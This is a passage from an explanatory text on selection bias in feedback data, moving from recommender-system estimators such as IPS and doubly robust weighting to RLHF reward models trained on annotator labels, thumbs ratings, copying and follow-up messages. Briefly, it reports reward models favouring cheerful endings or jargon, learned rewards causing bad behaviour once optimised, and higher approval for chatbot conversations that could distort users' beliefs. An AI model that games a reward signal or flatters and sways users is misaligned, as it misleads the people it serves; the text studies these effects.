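This self-normalised estimate has a small bias but usually varies less than plain IPS. In the example, its standard deviation is about 0.26. Unlike plain IPS, it always stays within the range of the ratings. It doesn't correct wrong propensities. If 0.02 is used in place of 0.01, it gives 2.33, which is too high, whereas the plain IPS estimate was too low.

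Another remedy is clipping, which replaces every propensity below some floor with the floor. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) explains that clipping reduces variance but adds bias. A floor of 0.02 here would cut the standard deviation to about 0.25 but bring back the 0.4-star error. That makes clipping a poor choice in this case, though it can be a good one when a few propensities are tiny.

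No weighting can help if a propensity is zero. Suppose the station never plays the disliked songs, so the listener never rates one. Plain IPS then gives an average of 1.0, because it counts the 800 disliked songs as zeros, and the self-normalised version gives 5.0, because it averages only the liked songs.

The doubly robust estimator adds a second source of information. The developer first predicts $\hat\delta_{ui}$ for every cell, filled or empty, and then uses the weighted observations only to correct those predictions. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, write it as

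$$\hat R_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\left(\hat\delta_{ui} + \frac{O_{ui}\,(\delta_{ui} - \hat\delta_{ui})}{\hat p_{ui}}\right)$$

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Suppose the developer predicts the liked songs correctly but guesses 1.5 stars for the disliked ones. With the correct propensity of 0.01, the correction removes the error and gives the true value of 1.8. With the wrong propensity of 0.02, the estimate is 2.0, which is still closer than the 1.4 from IPS. But if the developer guesses three stars for the disliked songs and also uses the wrong propensity, the estimate is 2.6, twice as far from the truth as IPS. Predictions learned from a sample full of favourites are likely to be too high for disliked songs.

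### Where the propensities come from

Schnabel and colleagues tested IPS on two data sets in which people had rated some items they chose themselves and others selected at random. They trained on the ratings of the chosen items and measured the error on the ratings of the random ones.

| Data | Squared error without weights | Squared error with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! songs | 1.891 | 0.989 |
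| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The Yahoo! data came from the LaunchCast study, and IPS cut the error by almost half. But to get the propensities, Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5 percent of the randomly chosen ratings, about 2,700 of them. They used Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rated} \mid r \text{ stars}) = \frac{P(r \text{ stars} \mid \text{rated})\;P(\text{rated})}{P(r \text{ stars})}$$

Ordinary logs provide both terms in the numerator. The denominator, the share of all songs that people would give $r$ stars, can only come from ratings of songs they didn't select.

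For the coats, 290 paid workers browsed an online shop for the coat they most wanted, then rated 24 they had looked at and 16 picked at random. Schnabel and colleagues estimated these propensities without any random ratings, using facts such as the worker's age and gender and whether the shop was promoting the coat. This assumes that, once those facts are known, whether a worker looks at a coat doesn't depend on how much they like it. That is hard to believe of people shopping for their favourite coat, and the error fell by only 9 percent. The data sets differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller gain to the propensities alone, but a method with no measure of taste can't correct for people's tendency to look at coats they like.

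Marlin and colleagues had already run into this difficulty when they corrected for missing ratings by modeling listeners' rating habits along with their tastes. When they estimated the propensities from random ratings by 400 other listeners and held them fixed, the average error on random songs was 0.71 stars, against 1.21 for a model that ignored the missing ratings. When the model learned the propensities too, with the earlier values only as a guide, much of the improvement disappeared. The model had settled on a solution in which nearly every missing rating was two stars. Incomplete ratings can fit many different assumptions about the missing ones, and more data of the same kind doesn't show which assumption is true.

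*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes setting the propensities as a major challenge. Many recommenders assume that propensities follow an item's popularity. Huang and colleagues found that corrections based on popularity alone or on the rating alone work only when that factor dominates. Using both is safer but takes far more data, because a propensity must be estimated for every combination of item and rating.

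### Selection in paid annotation

The most obvious kind of selection in recommender data comes from users choosing which items to rate. The standard RLHF pipeline avoids this because paid annotators label the pairs they are given. Selection still happens before and after labelling, though some of it is harmless.

Developers choose which prompts to send to raters. If they pick by topic or difficulty, the choice depends only on recorded text, so the labels are missing at random. Sending too many coding questions doesn't change which coding answer the reward model scores higher, but the model will be less reliable on subjects with few comparisons. A developer who wants the training data to match real use can weight each comparison by one over the probability of picking its prompt. These propensities are known exactly if someone records the sampling rule.

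Problems arise when a comparison's label affects whether it stays in the data. Suppose annotators compare two kinds of answer 100 times, prefer A in 15 cases and B in 5, and call the other 80 a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75 percent of the remaining comparisons, and the gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores is 1.1 points. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A wins 55 percent and the gap is 0.2. Annotators who skip pairs they find hard to judge have the same effect, but the ties are never recorded.

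Filtering for agreement has an even stronger effect. If people divide 60 to 40 on a pair of answers and the developer keeps the pair only when three annotators all agree, it survives 28 percent of the time. The more popular answer wins in 77 percent of those cases ($0.6^3$ against $0.4^3$). The fitted gap rises from 0.41 to 1.22, exactly three times the true one, and requiring $n$ unanimous annotators would multiply it by $n$. A pair on which people divide 95 to 5 survives 86 percent of the time. The data therefore contain fewer contested questions, and those that remain look more settled than they are. The order of the answers is still right, but the language model is also trained on the size of the gap, and a larger gap pulls harder against the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

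Some filtering is defensible. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators' answers express no preference at all, much as people in opinion surveys answer questions they have never thought about. They would exclude such answers or give them less weight. But they criticise the usual practice of filtering out items on which annotators disagree, since disagreement can also mean that people hold different values. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows that the people removed differed systematically from those who stayed, though not which verdict was right. Filtering annotators for quality therefore also affects whose values the data reflect.

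Outsiders can seldom correct for any of this. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), RLHF data sets don't reliably identify who gave each label, and they often lack detailed records of how tasks were assigned. Without those records, nobody can work out how likely a given annotator was to see a given pair. If a group of people never does annotation work, its propensity is zero.

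### When users write their own prompts

Many comparisons come from people who also wrote the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this as a problem of cause and effect, with the prompt and its two responses as the treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. A reward model can predict choices between texts that nobody has compared only if the texts a person sees are independent of that person's preferences and every kind of text has some chance of reaching every kind of person.

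Users who write their own prompts violate the first condition. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialist questions, get answers full of jargon and prefer such answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that jargon is good in medical answers generally, so that a frightened patient gets jargon too. Statisticians call this confounding, because expertise affects both which answers appear and which ones people like.

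Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested an extreme case on HH-RLHF, a public data set with two parts. In one, annotators asked for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was less harmful. The kind of prompt therefore reveals what the annotator was judging. To check whether a reward model could predict, for example, which reply to a provocation a person would find more helpful, the researchers used artificial labels for the combinations missing from the data. All three of their models scored just under 55 percent, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the researchers gave each kind of judge more of the other kind's prompts. A model designed to ignore the kind of prompt did better than a standard one once there was some mixing, but it also failed when there was none. IPS would have failed too, since the missing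 combinations had a propensity of zero.

Data can also have some overlap, but too little. Exact responses rarely recur, so the data need to contain every combination of relevant features. In UltraFeedback, truthful answers also tend to follow instructions well, with a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on subsets with different correlations, using labels calculated from truthfulness and instruction-following. They then tested the models on answers that tended to do well on one quality and poorly on the other.

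| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar answers | Accuracy when the qualities pull apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tests on more of the same data would notice very little. This matters because optimisation moves the language model away from that data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already found learned rewards that looked close to the true reward on the training data but led to bad behaviour once a policy optimised them.

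Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer to assign prompts and responses at random across a representative group of people. This removes the confounding, but people then judge answers to questions they never asked and may not care about, which is a real loss when the question is about someone's own code or marriage.

### Who volunteers feedback on chatbots

Selection is at least as severe for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as it was for songs. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The 372 developers they sampled, all regular users, had about 36,000 turns of conversation with the assistant and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6 percent. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

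People give feedback far more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a small trial of an AI agent for clinical genomics in which participants submitted 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations. They had agreed to take part in a study, so a consumer product probably won't get feedback at that rate.

There is much less evidence on who these volunteers are. One of the better-documented cases is compar:IA, a French government site where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues say in *compar:IA* (2026) that its users lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that schools and universities use it widely. The site requires no account and collects no demographic information,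 which probably brings in more voters but makes it impossible to reweight their votes to match the French population. The questions are also a selective sample, because people are reluctant to ask about confidential work on a site that publishes its data, and the operators remove the roughly 5 percent of conversations that seem to contain personal information.

Self-selection also makes thumbs ratings harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, got higher approval ratings when they had more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users may be more pleased with such conversations, or pleased users may be more likely to press the button in an emotional conversation than after a routine one. Thumbs alone can't show which explanation is right, but either would mislead a reward model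 trained on them.

### When uneven thumbs matter

Not all selection in thumbs does damage. Suppose a response satisfies a share $q$ of the people who see it. Satisfied people leave a thumbs-up with probability $p_+$ and dissatisfied people leave a thumbs-down with probability $p_-$. The expected ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is then

$$\frac{\text{up}}{\text{down}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

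If $p_+/p_-$ is the same for every response to a prompt, selection shifts all their log-odds by the same amount. This shift would make a recommender's estimates of how many people will like a film wrong every time. But RLHF depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model that uses the log-odds as its score would still train the language model correctly, even if unhappy users were twice as likely to press the button.

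Partial ratings do harm when the response itself changes who rates it. Suppose two answers each satisfy 80 percent of users. The first is plain, and 0.5 percent of satisfied users and 1 percent of dissatisfied users rate it, so 67 percent of its ratings are thumbs up. The second ends with a cheerful remark that doubles the rating rate among satisfied users to 1 percent, so 80 percent of its ratings are thumbs up. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score cheerful endings higher, although they made nobody more satisfied.

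### Weighting thumbs and asking at random

To remove that error with IPS, a developer would need separate propensities for cheerful and plain answers. No log contains them, because the user decides whether to react. The developer can estimate them from logged details such as the topic, the length of the conversation and how often the person has reacted before. As with the coats, this corrects for selection by topic or habit but not for selection by satisfaction.

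Some evidence suggests that IPS with poor information can do worse than ignoring the gaps. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations it never did, even with badly estimated propensities. Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they compared methods on their simulated copying data, measuring the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained. IPS lowered that share from 0.118 to 0.055 on HelpSteer, made almost no difference on UltraFeedback, and raised it from 0.554 to 0.591 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The doubly robust estimator helped on UltraFeedback and hurt on the other two. Part of the reason is that these methods are designed for real negative labels, and an answer that nobody copied isn't necessarily a bad one.

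Asking users about randomly chosen answers avoids much of this problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and users volunteer 4,000 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down, the same 0.6 percent rate as at Google. Approval among these ratings is 67 percent. The developer then picks 2,000 answers at random, asks the users whether they were satisfied, and everyone replies. If 80 percent say yes, about 800,000 of the million answers were satisfactory. The propensity to leave a rating is therefore about 0.5 percent for satisfied users and 1 percent for dissatisfied ones, so the developer can correct the volunteered ratings by counting each thumbs-up twice as much as each thumbs-down. Estimating separate propensities for cheerful and plain answers, or for medical and coding questions, would require a random sample large enough to divide into those groups.

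At such low volunteering rates, the random requests may be more useful as training data than for estimating weights. Asking after 1 percent of answers and getting a 60 percent reply rate would produce 6,000 labels, as many as the thumbs. The developer could also ask more often where mistakes do more harm, say after 10 percent of medical answers and 1 percent of the rest, and weight the replies by 10 and 100 respectively. The propensities would then be known, as the IPS proof assumes, because the developer set them.

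Products that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better already have most of what this requires, if they choose when to ask at random and record the probability of asking. However, they give up some control over data quality. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that a platform can't choose what its users ask or make them judge the same pair again. It proposes filtering users' choices by estimated reliability, but this filtering reintroduces a form of selection.

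Some people will ignore the request, and they may differ from those who answer. How much this matters depends on the response rate. If 85 percent reply and 80 percent of them are satisfied, then between 68 and 83 percent of everyone asked are satisfied, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. For the volunteered thumbs, the same calculation gives a range from 0.4 to 99.8 percent. For a consumer product, the width of the range would probably be somewhere in between. Its developer could narrow the range by following up with a small random sample of those who didn't reply, perhaps offering a small reward, and checking whether their answers differ.

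## What does it mean when a user does not react?

Few people press thumbs-down, but those who do clearly record that they disliked an answer. Clicks and copies have no equivalent signal of dislike. Someone who copies an answer into an email probably found it useful, but someone who doesn't may have disliked it, been satisfied just reading it, or stopped before reaching the useful part.

Hu and colleagues built a television recommender from the viewing records of about 300,000 set-top boxes, with no ratings. A viewer who hadn't watched a show might have disliked it, never heard of it or been busy at the time. Watching a show was also uncertain evidence of liking it, because people fall asleep or leave the set on. If a box stayed on one channel, the researchers therefore halved the weight of the third consecutive show and gave the fifth almost none.

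Standard matrix factorisation fails on such records. If a developer leaves out the empty cells, as is done with star ratings, every remaining cell holds a one, and a system that predicts one for everything fits the data perfectly. If the developer fills the empty cells with zeros, the system learns that people dislike nearly every show, including the ones it ought to recommend. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, call this second error exposure bias.

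### Weighting by confidence

Hu and colleagues kept the zeros but gave them little weight. Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times that viewer $u$ watched show $i$, with half a show counting as 0.5. Let $b_{ui}$ be 1 if $r_{ui}$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that guess is

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui}$$

and the system chooses the vectors $p_u$ and $q_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(b_{ui} - q_i^\top p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

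This sum covers every cell, empty or not. Hu and colleagues found that $\alpha = 40$ worked well, which gives a weight of 1 to a show the viewer never watched, 41 to a show watched once and 81 to a show watched twice. A second viewing makes it less likely that the person watched by accident, but it doesn't mean they like the show twice as much, since people may see their favourite film once and a passable series every week.

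To test this, Hu and colleagues trained their model on four weeks of viewing and ranked all 17,000 or so programmes for each viewer. They then measured how far down the list they had ranked the programmes each viewer watched for the first time in the following week. For this test they made confidence rise with the logarithm of viewing, because some boxes had recorded the same programme hundreds of times.

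| Method | Average position of shows watched (0% is the top) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular first | 16.5% |
| Factorising the viewing counts | 13.4% |
| Factorising watched or not, equal weights | 10.5% |
| Factorising watched or not, with confidence weights | 8.6% |

*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) still treats the method as a competitive benchmark. The method's main weakness is that it gives all zeros the same weight, which Hu and colleagues chose partly because it saves a great deal of computation. They acknowledged that an unwatched show on an obscure channel at three in the morning should get a different weight from one that the viewer probably noticed and skipped.

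### Ranking chosen items above the rest

Bayesian Personalised Ranking, which dates from 2009, learns from pairs of items instead of treating missing reactions as zeros. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that the items a user has not reacted to are the ones a recommender will later have to rank. A model flexible enough to fit a table of ones and zeros exactly would score all of those items zero, so it could not rank them.

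Their method assumes instead that a user prefers each item they chose to each item they didn't. Training repeatedly draws a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user chose and an item $j$ that they didn't, and adjusts the scores $\hat x$ to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat x_{ui} - \hat x_{uj}\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, plus a penalty on large parameters, with a user and two items in place of a prompt and two responses. Rendle and colleagues tested it on purchases from an online shop and on Netflix data. They removed the star ratings from the Netflix data, so the task was to predict which films people would rate. There, a model trained with this loss, using 8 numbers for each user and each film, ranked films about as well as a confidence-weighted model using 128.

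In Bayesian Personalised Ranking, the losing item is one the user didn't choose and may never have seen. An RLHF annotator, by contrast, reads both responses and rejects one.

Suppose 5 percent of users notice film A and 80 percent of those play it, while 50 percent notice film B and 20 percent of those play it. Then 4 percent of users play A and 10 percent play B. Assume also that users don't differ in taste and that playing one film doesn't affect playing the other. Among users who played exactly one of the two, 73 percent played B, so the method scores B higher. If everyone had noticed both films, 94 percent of such users would have played A. Without exposure data, the method's scores therefore reflect publicity as well as taste.

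A developer would make the same mistake by pairing copied answers with uncopied ones and training a reward model on the pairs as if annotators had judged them. The code would run without errors because the data would have the right format.

### Modelling whether people saw the item

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, try to work out which items each user saw. Their model has a hidden variable for each user-item pair, which is 1 if the user saw the item and 0 if not. If the user clicked the item, they must have seen it. Otherwise, the model estimates the probability that they did.

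Liang and colleagues use a normal distribution for this step, but the logic is easier to follow with plain probabilities. If $\mu$ is the chance that a user saw an item and $q$ is the chance that they would click on it if they did, then

$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\mu(1-q)}{1-\mu q}$$

Suppose a listener had a 50 percent chance of seeing each of two songs and played neither. If the model predicts a 90 percent chance that they would play the first song if they saw it, it estimates only a 9 percent chance that they did see it. If the prediction for the second song is 10 percent, the estimate is 47 percent. The model then refits everyone's tastes with these estimates as weights, re-estimates who saw what, and repeats both steps.

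One listener mostly played indie rock, including the band Florence and the Machine. The training data had no plays by this listener of the two most popular songs in the collection, one by Florence and the Machine and one by Katy Perry. The model's estimates suggested that the listener had probably not come across the first song and didn't care for the second. The first inference has some support, because the listener's play of that song was in the data held back for testing.

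When a fan hears a new song by a favourite band, dislikes it and does not react, the model tends to treat the song as unheard because it predicts that the fan would like it. It therefore discards evidence that the prediction is wrong.

The gains over confidence weighting were small. The share of held-out items that reached the top 20 recommendations rose from 19.5 to 20.1 percent for songs and from 12.8 to 13.9 percent for bookmarked papers, but fell from 12.2 to 11.8 percent for visits to places. Liang and colleagues also found that when they fixed $\mu$ in advance, results depended heavily on the value they chose. Using each paper's topics to estimate whether a researcher would have come across it raised the figure for bookmarks to 14.4 percent. Location can similarly help estimate exposure to restaurants, since never having eaten at a place in Las Vegas doesn't show whether a New Yorker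 would like its food.

Chatbot developers can determine exposure more easily than recommender-system developers can, because they know which answer appeared on the screen, though not how much of it the user read. It is harder for them to know whether a satisfied user would do anything that the system records.

### Learning from likes alone

Statisticians call this kind of problem positive-unlabelled learning. Some cases are known positives, and the rest are an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) combines positive-unlabelled learning with inverse propensity scoring.

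Let $Y_n$ be 1 if the user copied answer $n$, and let $t_n$ be the chance that someone who likes the answer copies it. Assume that nobody copies an answer they dislike. Write $\ell_n^+$ for the model's loss if the user liked the answer and $\ell_n^-$ for its loss if they didn't. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left[\frac{Y_n}{t_n}\,\ell_n^+ + \left(1 - \frac{Y_n}{t_n}\right)\ell_n^-\right]$$

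This is right on average because the expected value of $Y_n/t_n$ is the chance that the user liked the answer. Suppose users like 800 of 1,000 answers and copy one in eight of the ones they like, which gives 100 copies. Each copied answer then counts as eight likes and minus seven dislikes, and each uncopied answer counts as one dislike. The totals are 800 likes and $900 - 700 = 200$ dislikes, which match the true numbers.

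The arithmetic depends on knowing that a user has a one-in-eight chance of copying an answer they like. Many positive-unlabelled methods need less information because they assume this chance is the same for every answer. Under that assumption, copy rates understate how much people like each answer but still rank the answers correctly. The assumption seems unrealistic for chatbots, since people have more reason to copy a piece of code than a reply to a remark about their day.

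As with thumbs, it does no harm in RLHF if people copy more on some subjects than on others, but it does if features of the response itself affect how often people who like it copy it. Suppose 80 percent of users like a clear explanation of a bug and one in eight of those copy it, while 50 percent like a block of replacement code and 40 percent of those copy it. Then 10 percent of users copy the explanation and 20 percent copy the code, so a reward model trained on copying would push the language model towards the code, even though fewer people like it.

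### Copying as preference times action

Wang and colleagues designed their method, ImplicitRM, for the case where the chance of copying varies between answers and nobody knows it. They write a copy as a product:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, and $T$ is 1 if the user can act on liking it. The user copies the answer only when both are 1. The two variables give four groups, and the developer can directly observe only one.

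ImplicitRM has two estimators, small neural networks that sit on top of the same frozen language model. One predicts the chance $a$ that a user likes the answer, and after training it serves as the reward model. The other predicts the chance $b$ that the user acts. A copied answer certainly belongs to the liked and active group. For an uncopied answer, the two estimates give the probability of each remaining group:

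| Group | Probability if the user didn't copy |
|---|---|
| Liked, passive | $a(1-b)/(1-ab)$ |
| Disliked, active | $(1-a)b/(1-ab)$ |
| Disliked, passive | $(1-a)(1-b)/(1-ab)$ |

This is the formula for unseen songs, with acting in place of seeing. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.125, there is a 78 percent chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy.

Training alternates between two steps. The system first computes the group probabilities. It then holds them fixed while it adjusts the preference estimator towards the total probability of the liked groups and the action estimator towards the total probability of the active groups. It repeats both steps, using the new estimates to recompute the group probabilities.

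Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with a naive method that treats every uncopied answer as disliked, and with 14 other methods. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Bayesian Personalised Ranking | 0.086 | 0.384 | 0.523 |
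| Best competing method on each data set | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain IPS did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer. Bayesian Personalised Ranking did worse than the naive method on two data sets, but $R^2$ is a harsh test for a method that learns only differences between scores.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models to refuse harmful requests. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.838 for safety on the HarmBench benchmark after training with the naive reward model, and 0.926 after training with ImplicitRM.

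Disabling either half of the method reduced $R^2$ to 0.22–0.24 on HelpSteer, 0.39–0.45 on UltraFeedback, and 0.65–0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Wang and colleagues describe one of the two ablated versions as never counting an uncopied answer as liked. That should make the preference estimator's loss identical to the naive one, yet they report an $R^2$ of 0.244 for this version on HelpSteer, twice the naive figure. They also swap the two versions' labels between the text and the table, so the ablations are weak evidence for what each half contributes.

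### Many explanations for one copy rate

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities equal the true ones. But the method calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of liking and acting, so the proof assumes what the method is supposed to find.

Copying data can't supply the missing information. The chance of a copy is $a \times b$, and the likelihood that the method maximises depends on nothing else. Suppose users copy 10 percent of a certain kind of answer. Two very different explanations fit equally well:

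| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answer | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of acting | 12.5% | 50% |
| Predicted copy rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a user who didn't copy liked it | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| Average target for the preference estimator | 80% | 20% |

The last row shows that the alternating updates don't help choose between the two explanations. Under the first, the preference estimator's target is 1 for the 10 percent of answers that users copied and 0.778 for the other 90 percent, which averages 0.8. The estimator already outputs 0.8, so the updates don't change it. Under the second, it stays at 0.2. As with the missing song ratings, more data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

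The two factors can also swap roles. If $a$ described the chance of acting and $b$ the chance of liking, the likelihood would be the same, and the developer would be using a model of copying habits as a reward model. The two estimators have the same architecture and read the same text, so they differ only in their random starting values. If they started out identical, they would receive identical updates and both settle at the square root of the copy rate, or 32 percent in this example.

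ImplicitRM may have done so well in the experiments partly because the simulated data were easier than real copying data. To simulate copies, Wang and colleagues turned each explicit label into liked or disliked, then marked some of the liked answers as copied. As they describe the procedure, every liked answer had the same chance of being copied, whatever its text. The simulation therefore left out the difference between code and conversation that the method is meant to handle.

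Some of the gain in $R^2$ could also come from a change in the scale of the predictions. Suppose users like half of all answers, the text shows clearly which half, and users copy half of the answers they like. The naive method learns to predict 0.5 for liked answers and 0 for the others, and its $R^2$ is 0.50. Taking the square root of each prediction, as the two identical estimators would, raises $R^2$ to 0.83 without changing the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues report only measures of numerical error for their reward models, not how often the better of two answers scored higher. The safety results suggest that something more than scale improved, but they cover only one kind of task and rely on an AI judge.

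### What would separate liking from acting

A developer who wants to choose between the explanations needs an extra assumption or extra data. One assumption is that acting depends only on circumstances, such as whether the user is on a phone or a computer, and liking depends only on the answer. Comparing copy rates on the same device would then rank the answers correctly, though it wouldn't show how many people liked them. The assumption fails whenever the answer itself affects copying, for example because it contains a block of code.

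Another approach uses two kinds of behaviour to estimate how many answers users like. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose users copy 10 percent of answers and share 4 percent, and those who like an answer decide independently whether to copy it and whether to share it. The fraction of shared answers that were also copied then gives the chance that a user copies an answer they like. If users both copy and share 0.5 percent of answers, that chance is 0.5/4, or 12.5 percent, so users like 10/12.5, or 80 percent, of answers. If the overlap is 2 percent, the chance is 50 percent and users like only 20 percent.

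The method's weak point is its assumption that copying and sharing are independent. Some people do both often and others never do either, which increases the overlap and makes answers look less popular than they are.

Asking a random sample of users is safer, as it was for thumbs. If 80 percent of them say they liked answers of this kind, the chance that a user who likes one will copy it must be 12.5 percent. With a separate sample for each kind of response, the developer can then learn from copying in far more conversations than anyone could ask about.

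Even then, copying an answer counts as positive feedback only if it means approval, and people also copy answers to complain about them, check them elsewhere or repair them. Wang and colleagues name misclicks as a limitation, and much deliberate copying should count as one too.

### Corrections, retries and edits

Chatbot users often say what was wrong with an answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied follow-up messages in two public chat collections. It distinguishes praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. The paper calls all of this feedback implicit, although "that's wrong" is a deliberate judgement and only rephrasing requires much interpretation.

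In the 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but very little of it was praise. Unlike copying, which mainly signals satisfaction, follow-up messages therefore mainly record dissatisfaction. A user who sends no follow-up may have got what they wanted or given up.

Finding this feedback automatically is difficult. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. Other researchers have had trouble getting much detail from chat logs. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), most of the usable material in an earlier project, WildFeedback, consisted of short retries and terse follow-ups.

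Praise can also be a poor training signal. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for complying with a harmful request. Rewarding every praised answer would teach a model to comply with such requests.

Liu and colleagues then tried to use complaints for training. They had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer, either using the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained small models from 2023 on the rewritten answers. For Mistral-7B trained on one collection, using the complaints raised the score on a set of short questions from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 10, but lowered the score on longer and more complex requests from 51.7 to 31.8 on a different scale.

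One reason may be that a complaint often adds a requirement that wasn't in the original request. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe would learn to guess. When they had a language model sort feedback from real chats, it judged that only 48 percent would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest is useful for personalisation but misleading for a reward model that pools all users.

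Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the feedback that applied generally and had models revise the criticised answers with and without it. A larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the feedback and 70 percent without it. A smaller model did so in 53 percent with it and 26 percent without. When an AI judge compared the two revisions, it chose the one written without feedback more often. Even where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34 percent of the larger model's cases and 54 percent of the smaller one's.

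This casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' negative results, because they too relied on automated scoring. But the figures for fixing problems in real chats are also uncertain. Another language model judged whether each revision addressed the complaint, and its judgments agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance. Revisions written with the complaint in view also have an obvious advantage on that test. The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted errors, because human and automated verdicts on those agreed well. Feedback on these answers raised the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 percent and the smaller one's from 43 to 78 percent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on the feedback, so it is still unknown whether the benefit carries over to training.

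Edits and regenerated answers come closer to a real comparison than copying does. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft has seen the original and rejected it in favor of their own version. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that learned preferences from such edits. These edits are still a selective sample, because people tend to edit drafts that are nearly good enough and throw away the bad ones.

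When a user asks for another answer and keeps the second, they have usually read at least part of the first. This gives evidence of what the user saw, which Bayesian Personalised Ranking lacks. But some people ask for another answer out of curiosity, and some stop at the second because they are tired of looking.

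## How do order and presentation change the choice?

A user who regenerates an answer reads the first one before the second, and that order may affect which one they keep. Search researchers have studied such effects closely because people click most often near the top of a list of results. They do this partly because the best results are usually there and partly because of position bias, which is the effect of an item's position, apart from its quality, on whether people choose it.

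### Watching people search

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell students using Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They mostly read down the list. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83 percent of the time. About half the time, they did not look at the result just below the one they clicked.

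To separate the effects of quality and position, the researchers studied a second group of students, 16 of whom had usable recordings. They secretly swapped Google's top two results for some students, reversed the whole page for others, and left it unchanged for the rest. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked. The table covers searches in which the judges rated one of the top two results above the other and the student clicked only one of them.

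| Page the students saw | Clicked the better result when it was first | Clicked the better result when it was second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

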